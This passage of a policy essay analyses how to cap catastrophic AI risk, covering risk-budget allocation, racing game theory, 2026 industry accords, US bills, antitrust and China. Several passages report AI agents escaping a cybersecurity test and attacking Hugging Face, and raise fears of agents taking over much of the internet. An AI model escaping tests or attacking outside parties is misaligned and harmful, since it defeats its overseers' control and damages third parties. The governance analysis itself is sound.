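If a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe counts as one point, the annual ceiling of 1 in 10,000 is 100 points. Under equal shares, each of the five developers gets 20. A developer can then make ten releases a year if each carries 2 points, but none if each carries 25. Equal shares therefore reward safety without anyone having to decide which company deserves more. But a large company might set up subsidiaries to claim extra shares, and the existing developers would resist giving up part of their shares to a newcomer.

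The regulator also has to decide whether a developer can shift part of its risk allowance from one danger to another. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators faced this choice with rocket launches. The regulators first set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The total hardly changed, but a launch with little toxic risk could now carry slightly more risk from debris. An AI developer with the same freedom could concentrate on whichever danger was cheapest to reduce.

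An auction would go further by letting companies bid for points. Suppose one release would earn $2 billion and use 10 points, and another would earn $1 billion and use 2. The first developer could pay up to $200 million a point and the second up to $500 million, so the developer of the safer release could outbid the first. The government could give the proceeds to the people exposed to the risk, which would partly compensate them in advance.

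However, an auction works badly if developers estimate their own risks. Suppose two companies each have a release that would earn $1 billion and carries 10 points of risk. One estimates this correctly and bids up to $100 million a point. The other thinks its release carries only 2 points and bids up to $500 million a point. The optimist wins, buys 2 points and uses 10, so the auction recreates the unilateralist's curse. Inspectors can measure a factory's emissions to enforce pollution permits, but nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe in this way, so an independent body would have to assign the points before the bidding. Bids also reflect profit, so a company with a popular entertainment product might outbid one with a useful medical tool.

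Giving priority to safer developers avoids that last problem. The regulator ranks proposed releases by how much public benefit they offer for each point of risk, and approves them in order until the risk budget runs out. With accurate rankings, this would get the most benefit from the permitted risk. But current rankings of developers disagree too much to decide who may operate. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scheme would also reward developers for looking safe, and the company in first place could use its head start to stay there.

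The fourth possibility is a single joint project. If the five developers merged their work and made four major decisions a year instead of twenty, each decision could use 25 points. If each used only 5, the yearly risk would be a fifth of the ceiling. The members would not have to race each other, and they could share everything they learned about safety. But no competitor would be there to expose the leaders' mistakes, and whoever controlled the project would have enormous power. The owners would still have a reason to ignore harm to outsiders. And if a country outside the project built its own model, that model's risk would add to the project's.

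Whichever method a regulator chose, it could borrow a precaution from nuclear power. In 1985, according to the NRC, its advisers supported the principle that no single issue or accident should account for more than about 10% of any numerical objective. For AI, this would cap each release at 10 points, even if its developer had won more at auction. One badly wrong estimate would then be less likely to use up the whole budget.

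Equal shares look like the best place to start, because they require the fewest judgements about which company is safest or whose product is worth most. The regulator would still need someone independent to estimate the risk of each release, and those estimates will be rough for years. In the meantime, it could limit something it can count, such as the number of large training runs and major releases by each developer each year. A cap would stop total risk from growing just because more companies were making more decisions, but it would not guarantee a total of 1 in 10,000, since a single reckless release could exceed that.

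## Binding companies and countries to a common limit

A cap on training runs and releases reduces risk only if developers keep to it, and each developer may do best if its rivals slow down while it carries on. Some limits hold because nobody gains by breaking them, while others need someone outside the industry to enforce them.

### When two developers can restrain each other

Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 4. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns 1. Each developer that races also creates a danger of disaster, which lowers both developers' expected payoffs by *d*. The table shows one developer's payoff when this danger is small and when it is large.

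| Danger and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Small danger (*d* = 1), hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Small danger (*d* = 1), race | 4 | 2 |
| Large danger (*d* = 2.5), hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Large danger (*d* = 2.5), race | 2.5 | −1 |

When the danger is small, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies. To make restraint worthwhile, an enforcer must impose a penalty larger than the gain from racing, which is 1 if the rival holds back and 2 if it races. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the penalty must be four times as large.

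Developers that face each other repeatedly can sometimes do without an enforcer. Suppose they choose again every quarter, and a developer that catches its rival racing will race from then on. A cheat earns 4 a quarter until the rival notices and 2 a quarter afterwards, instead of a steady 3. Cheating does not pay if

*δ*ᵏ ≥ 1/2,

where *δ* is how much a developer values the next quarter compared with this one, and *k* is the number of quarters before its rival notices. If *δ* is 0.8, restraint lasts as long as rivals notice within three quarters. If *δ* is 0.6, they have to notice within one. A developer that expects somebody to win the race soon cares little about later quarters, so restraint is hardest to sustain when the most powerful systems seem close.

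When the danger is large, each developer does best by copying its rival. Neither gains by breaking an agreement to hold back, so they need no penalty. But a developer that expects its rival to race will race too, and with these numbers it holds back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Inspectors who can confirm what each side is doing may be enough. (If *d* is above 3, a developer holds back even if its rival races.)

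Real developers disagree about how large the danger *d* is. One that thinks it is small will race, which gives the others reason to follow, so a single company can undo an agreement among several that are worried. The game also leaves out harm to outsiders, so even a limit that developers willingly keep may be too loose.

An arrangement to limit AI development therefore depends on whom it binds, who checks, what a breach costs and who stays outside.

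### A letter, an essay and an accord

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

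The letter called for the means to make and verify an agreement, which developers need if they already think the danger is large. It was not binding and did not specify a pace for AI development. Some signatories were blunter. Axios reported that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down."

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought that even an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

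1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would do the checking in the game. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for others. But a bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank, while an evaluator invited by a company can report a breach but cannot stop it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, adds that the companies have not given evaluators fully employee-like access because they also want to protect their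 trade secrets.

President Trump then signed the White House accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that monitoring, to work with an outside auditor, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee the other three layers.

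None of these layers limits how fast a company may go or how capable its models may become, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still race. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord also creates no common auditor or single testing method. Each company's auditors report to its own board committee, so rivals still cannot see whether it is being careful. The only penalty for a breach is damage to the company's reputation. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but that they add no legal requirements. The commitments do not apply at all to developers outside the six companies, including all Chinese developers.

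The accord has some use as a draft for legislation. The signatories agreed to meet to set shared standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the companies already employ auditors, Congress could more easily give their findings legal force than create a new system of inspection.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Antitrust law may prevent the second step of Amodei's plan. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors from conspiring to limit competition, and a promise between rivals to develop products more slowly looks like such a conspiracy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that a court could treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A statute that softens the rules for joint research would give the companies only partial protection. The lawyer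 Nicholas Felstead had raised the problem before Amodei's essay. His *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (June 2026) says that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause, and his *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the risk of an investigation alone can deter joint safety testing that would benefit the public.

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The request later grew, or at least officials understood it to be broader. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

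Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that the leading companies wanted rules to keep newcomers out and permission to stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Some members of Congress shared this worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

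Others thought the companies didn't need an exemption. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so. Sam Altman also declined to wait for one, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any company with a specific concern to come and see him.

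Lehane and Amodei were partly talking about different things. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signs of an intrusion and ways to stop it. Mondaq notes that this policy does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, model capabilities or release timing. Lehane's talks appear to have been about general safety cooperation, not a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. He could therefore be right that his talks needed no waiver, and Amodei could be right that a deal on speed would need one.

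A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control (such as a model escaping), cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It, too, would give them no clear right to coordinate the pace of development, for example by agreeing on when to train their next models.

A law that sets the limit avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that slows down to comply with a statute has not conspired with anyone. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a statute. A law does not resolve Ferguson's other worry, that the companies would lobby for rules that suit them.

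### What the law requires and what Congress is considering

European laws and American state laws already require the largest developers mostly to assess risks and report on them. Two federal proposals would let the government stop development or release. The table compares these laws and bills. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes the draft in the last row, which Anthropic has been promoting in Washington.

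| Law or bill | Main duties | Who checks | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the EU market |
| California (in force) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
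| New York (from January 2027) | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Frontier Act (bill) | Undergo audits and assessments that depend on the company's revenue and resources | Independent organisations with a federal licence | Suspension of development for "imminent catastrophic risk"; civil or criminal penalties |
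| Anthropic's draft (proposal) | Submit to periodic outside evaluation | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge can halt a release |

The state fines are far too small to change a developer's choice in the game. California's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size earns $1 million in less than 18 hours. The EU's 3% fine is larger but amounts to about 11 days' sales. The Commission's stronger sanction is to take a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company from training and using the model in California.

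The two American proposals would work differently in an emergency. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development directly, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to persuade a judge, and no other agency could order a developer to stop releasing a model.

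Anthropic's version protects companies against arbitrary orders, which is understandable after officials shut down Fable 5 with a letter that gave no details. But it lets a developer pay its own evaluator, provided the payment does not affect the evaluator's independence. Every later step depends on the evaluator raising the alarm, so a careless company would put pressure on the evaluator. A government could remove most of the conflict of interest by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.

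Congress was considering several other proposals in the autumn. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a working way to shut them down. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require safeguards and give the government a role in testing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of 20 years for people who develop it.

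The ban comes closest to changing the incentives, because executives cannot treat prison as a business expense. It would also need a workable definition of the systems it covers. Sanders and Casar define them as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", but some companies might say they have already built one while others insist that nobody has.

Bills that this Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one meets in January 2027. If any pass before then, it will most likely be as part of the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that lawmakers have added the Banks–Schiff proposal to that bill. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that they were also negotiating to add three bills on chip exports, and that the Democrats' victories in November had made safety legislation more likely. Most of the debate over binding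 limits will therefore take place in the new Congress.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed what such legislation should contain. In his view no one should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in more detail:

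- Developers would have to assess risks when they begin to train a frontier model and when they first use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or outsiders with its approval, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use under a clear procedure.
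- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could block them.

The first principle would cover dangers that arise before release, such as theft of the model or agents that escape during a test. Mowshowitz doubts that risk reports will have much effect unless somebody decides whether they are good enough. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one framework for the law and another for itself. He expects that a company such as xAI or Meta could satisfy the rules for risk reports without becoming any safer.

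The waiting period is the most original of the five. It is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one, which then builds the next even faster. A fixed wait slows progress most when development is fastest. If a new generation takes six months to build, adding 90 days would lengthen the cycle to nine months and slow progress by a third. If AI later cut the six months to one, the same wait would lengthen the cycle to four months and slow progress by three-quarters. However fast the research became, no developer could go through more than about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait.

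These figures exaggerate the effect, because a developer could keep working with its older models during the wait. The rule is also hard to enforce because it bans a particular use of a model. An inspector can confirm that a model is not on sale, but it is harder to detect an engineer asking the new model for help with one small part of the next. The embedded evaluators would have to watch how staff used each model day to day. As with marginal risk, the agency would need a fixed baseline, or a developer could split one large improvement into several small ones.

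Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait, at most a quarter of the period Amodei wants the law to require. The game would predict this gap for a company that is willing to hold back but cannot be sure its rivals will.

Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Without these provisions, a company could accept a weak federal law in exchange for protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws.

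The plan disappoints people who want a ban. Amodei still calls a pause or stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think his proposal would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would help separate a fear of China from a belief that the risk is worth taking, since someone who objects only out of fear of China should support a verified global pause.

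### The limit without an enforcer

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published one by Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They proposed evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, beginning with proof that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

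They suggested measuring the thresholds with perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI has begun to publish its figures, although they are commercially sensitive.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for a common limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's numbers, which come from its internal code. People have no perplexity score that corresponds to understanding, so a regulator could not use the measure to tell how far a model had surpassed them.

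Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They call the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence "one that society must answer", but they give governments no particular role in answering it. Amodei, by contrast, would give public authorities the power to block a model.

They did precisely describe one problem, which is that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its rivals were following similar standards. In the version of the game where the danger is large, that uncertainty alone can start a race, and a shared measure that everyone trusted might be enough to prevent it. But if a developer thinks the danger is small, the measure only shows everyone that this developer is racing. The two essays are compatible, so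 Congress could use a common measure of capability to decide when the legal duties Amodei proposes apply.

### Regulatory capture and ordinary law

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. He also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Ferguson's remark about moats is a version of the same charge.

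Amodei replied at the time that California's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for federal rules has a similar exemption. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. A typical start-up would fall far below these thresholds.

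That answers the complaint about small companies but not the one about challengers. A rival that grew past the threshold would have to pay for audits, evaluators and lawyers just as it began to threaten the leaders, who could afford those costs more easily. A slowdown would also preserve the leaders' positions while it lasted. Regulatory capture is therefore a real danger even if Anthropic is sincere.

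A company's motives aren't a good reason to reject every limit, because they are weak evidence of whether its proposed rule would work, and critics on the left think Amodei's proposals would restrain Anthropic too little. Who controls each step matters more. Letting companies choose their evaluators and write the tests would invite regulatory capture, which would be harder if the public set the limit and paid the inspectors, no matter who proposed the rule.

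Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, sees less need for special rules. She argues that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and don't exempt AI. On this view, regulators should treat an AI company like any other manufacturer. They could act without waiting for Congress, and the companies would get no special privileges in return for accepting oversight.

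Her argument is strong against a broad antitrust waiver. It also covers many familiar harms, such as a chatbot that misleads customers or leaks their data. But these laws usually apply only after somebody has sold a product or suffered a harm, and a company can endanger people with a model it never sells. Since developers need no licence, an official would have to show that a particular model was defective before acting against it. Nobody could punish a company after the worst kind of disaster. Amodei would keep ordinary liability and add rules that apply beforehand. This seems right, because each covers cases the other misses.

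### Agreements between countries

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. In September, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments agreed to hold further talks. Amodei welcomed this. The hotline could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit development or let either country inspect the other.

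No world government can fine a country that races to develop AI, so a treaty has to rely on each country either believing that the shared danger is large or being able to detect a breach quickly and respond. Past treaties show how much verification matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles.

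AI would be somewhere between the two. Inspectors could find a large data centre and ask what its chips were doing, but they would struggle to find a small group of researchers with a new method that needed fewer chips. A treaty would probably be better at limiting the largest training runs than at limiting research into more efficient methods.

Countries that make an agreement can also put economic pressure on others to join. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and eventually every country joined. Countries that make advanced chips could do the same for AI by offering a reliable supply to countries that accept inspections.

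American policy currently uses chips to keep China behind. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that officials will judge applications case by case and have not stated what factors they will consider. A Chinese developer therefore has no set of safety measures it could adopt to get access, and the rule gives China no reason to join a common limit.

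### Whether a slower America would lose its lead

In September, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. A December analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, challenges the underlying assumption that Chinese developers would keep going at the same speed.

One author estimates that China is about 6 to 7 months behind the United States in AI, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind without American advances to follow. The author calls following these advances "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save energy. Drafting includes distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, as well as published research, leaks, theft and cheaper access to training data.

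The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compares models by their public release dates. The author thinks these dates understate the American lead by about two months, because American companies often keep their best models private for a while. The second figure is based on computing power, of which the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation removes about half of that lead.

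A rough calculation shows how much a slowdown might shorten the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if the lead without drafting is 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If American companies gave up half of their computing power for frontier development, that lead would eventually fall to 9.75 months. The actual lead would be nearly five months if drafting still cut it in half, or just over three if drafting still cut it by a fixed 6.5 months. The United States would stay ahead in both cases. If the companies gave up three-quarters of that computing power, the actual lead would be about three months in the first case and zero in the second.

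The author similarly concludes that limits on computing power or on the use of AI in AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If companies instead kept developing models at full speed but waited longer to release them, the true gap would probably stay the same or even widen, because Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from. The delay would give testers more time but wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies, so it would do little about dangers that arise before release.

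These estimates are based on little evidence, and the estimate of how much distillation helps relies partly on a few experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Distillation may also be becoming less useful. Anthropic claims that early evidence shows its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, China will fall further behind even without an American slowdown, but a slowdown would no longer deprive it of much. The gap between Chinese and American models also varies by skill, and it is smallest in software engineering, the skill most useful for building new models and for cyberattacks.

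If each fixed 90-day waiting period delayed American companies by the full 90 days, and Chinese developers did not slow down at all, the 6.5-month American lead would last only about two model generations. Both assumptions are too pessimistic, since American researchers would keep working during the wait and Chinese developers would have less to copy. Still, Congress would be wise to review the effect on the lead after the first year.

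The November chip rule could give it more room. ChinaTalk estimates that rented foreign computing power makes up about a fifth of China's supply and a third of what it can use for the most advanced training, but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. If the Chinese developer Moonshot lost all foreign computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with the company cited in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Other Chinese developers depend less on rented chips, and several are working with Huawei to replace them.

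But a larger lead may not persuade Washington to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people there how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to fear China, such as its abundant electricity or its supply of scientists, even though neither makes up for its shortage of advanced chips. People who want a bigger lead before slowing down may also support faster American development to get it.

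Congress could settle the question by writing a number into the law. The 90-day wait might apply while the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by at least four months on an agreed index, and shorten if the gap closed. Developers would then know in advance when competition could excuse them from the limit, and an independent body would decide whether that point had come. China could end the American slowdown by catching up, so the rule would work best as a temporary measure while the two governments tried to negotiate a limit that bound both.

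## Whether a few technologists can decide for everyone

A common limit may take years to negotiate. Until one exists, the people who run the leading AI companies will keep deciding how much risk everyone else bears. One argument for leaving the decision to them, or to some other small group, is that they understand the technology better than the public does and can act faster than a legislature.

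### Three kinds of concentrated control

One company could lead by so much that it largely decides how much risk society bears. Anthropic's strategy comes closest to this. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads the field, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

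A handful of companies could instead decide together. Demis Hassabis, who recently stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, has been working on a joint industry and government body to set safety standards. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, fears companies would have too much influence over how such a body operates and who pays for it.

A government could instead run a single AI project itself, as the United States did when it built the first atomic bombs. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that major governments could set up a project for many existing developers to join.

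### The case for a few

People who train a model see failures that outsiders may never hear about, and that knowledge matters even for a simple question such as when to pause. In September, Amodei argued that the pause many people wanted in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to show researchers the dangers they needed to study. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a public that had voted for a pause in 2023 would have given up some benefits and learned very little.

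The argument from speed is weaker. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Legislatures are slow, but officials ordered Fable 5 off the market three days after its release because they already had the legal power to do so. The need for speed is a reason to give somebody authority in advance, but that person does not have to be the one who built the model.

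Concentration also leaves fewer parties able to act rashly. In the earlier example of five developers that might each wrongly approve a dangerous model, the chance of a release falls from 41% to 10% if only one of them can build it. Requiring a majority vote among all five would be safer than leaving the decision to one company, because it would cut the chance to 0.9%.

A developer that is six months ahead can stop for three months to test for safety and still finish first. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. A government that merged the American companies could use the country's whole lead over China, which one ChinaTalk author put at six to seven months. However, nothing obliges whoever has the lead to use it for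 safety rather than to sell more or get further ahead.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group judges better than its members do. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. An odd number of people, *n*, vote on it, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. To find the probability that the majority is right, we add up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of them are right:

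*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*.

If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one judge. With eleven judges the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

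An expert who is right 80% of the time is more accurate than the group of eleven but much less accurate than the group of 101. It takes 17 ordinary judges to overtake her. The table also includes a panel of eleven experts, each as accurate as she is. The last column shows each group's accuracy if, half the time, all its members give the same answer because they rely on the same source, which is as reliable as one member of the group.

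| Who decides | Right if judgements are independent | Right if all judge alike half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 people, each right 60% of the time | 75% | 68% |
| One expert, right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| 101 people, each right 60% of the time | 98% | 79% |
| 11 experts, each right 80% of the time | 99% | 89% |

Shared errors are enough to make the crowd of 101 slightly less accurate than the single expert. They can reduce accuracy further if everyone depends on the same evidence. If every judge relies on one safety test that gives the wrong result 10% of the time, the majority will be right in only about 90% of cases, however many judges there are, because a wrong result misleads most of them at once.

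Frontier developers probably share many of their mistakes, so agreement among five chief executives is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent judges. Members of the public share sources too, and on a technical question most of them may do no better than guess. If a popular misconception makes each person more likely to be wrong than right, a bigger group makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 101 independent judges who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

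The theorem therefore favours a panel of experts with different sources and methods for technical questions. It gives little support for relying on a single brilliant technologist, who ranks third of four in the first column and still ranks below the panel in the second.

### Questions without a correct answer

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. It can apply to whether an AI project has more than a 1% chance of ending in disaster, which is a question of fact even if nobody ever learns the answer. But whether people should accept that chance is a value judgement. Ada and Bram have different limits, but neither has made a mistake, so it makes no sense to say that one of them is right 80% of the time.

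The reason to have 101 citizens vote on a risk limit is to find out how much risk most of them will accept. An AI researcher may cast a better-informed vote because she understands what an AI disaster would be like, but once the other voters understand that too, her willingness to risk it deserves no more weight than a nurse's.

A decision to release a model involves both questions, so it is easy to overstate what expertise can settle. The panel of eleven experts could be 99% reliable about whether a project exceeds the limit and still have no special ability to choose the limit.

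### Brennan's epistocracy and Landemore's reply

The philosopher Jason Brennan makes a broader case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that people have a right to expect competence and good faith from anyone who exercises power over them. Nobody would accept a murder verdict from jurors who had ignored the evidence, and he thinks electorates often behave like such a jury. One vote almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. He therefore takes seriously several forms of epistocracy, such as requiring people to pass a test before they can vote or letting a council of well-informed citizens veto bad laws.

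Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, replies to Jason Brennan in *Debating Democracy*, a book they wrote together. She thinks a large and varied group has an advantage over a small elite because people with the same training tend to get stuck at the same point in a problem, and somebody with a different background may see a solution. Nobody can know in advance whose perspective will help with the next problem, so it is dangerous to exclude anyone permanently. She would choose assemblies by lottery and give their members time to learn and deliberate.

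Landemore's point about similar minds is essentially that they make the same errors, which counts against leaving AI to a few people who have worked in the same laboratories. It is less convincing for narrow technical estimates. A hundred people who know no biology will not help much in judging whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen. But their variety is valuable for choosing a limit or noticing a harm that specialists have overlooked, as participants in OpenAI's 2023 exercise did.

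Even if Brennan is right about voters, his theory does little to justify letting AI executives decide for everyone. His epistocrats would have to demonstrate their knowledge in a way others could check, while executives get their position by founding a company or satisfying its board. He also requires good faith, which is a problem for anyone who stands to gain from a particular answer. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund states the general objection to rule by experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor usually knows more about an illness than her patient does, but she still needs his permission to operate.

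### The people who choose to build

The people who build frontier AI are a self-selected group among those who understand it. Suppose four equally able researchers put the chance of disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, and each is willing to work on the technology only if the chance is below 2%. The first two join an AI company. Their average estimate is 0.55%, while the average of all four is about 15%. A government that consults only the company's researchers will get an average estimate about 28 times lower than if it had consulted all four, even if everyone at the company is honest and careful.

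The same thing happens with risk tolerance. If all four agreed that the chance was 1%, only those willing to accept more than that would join.

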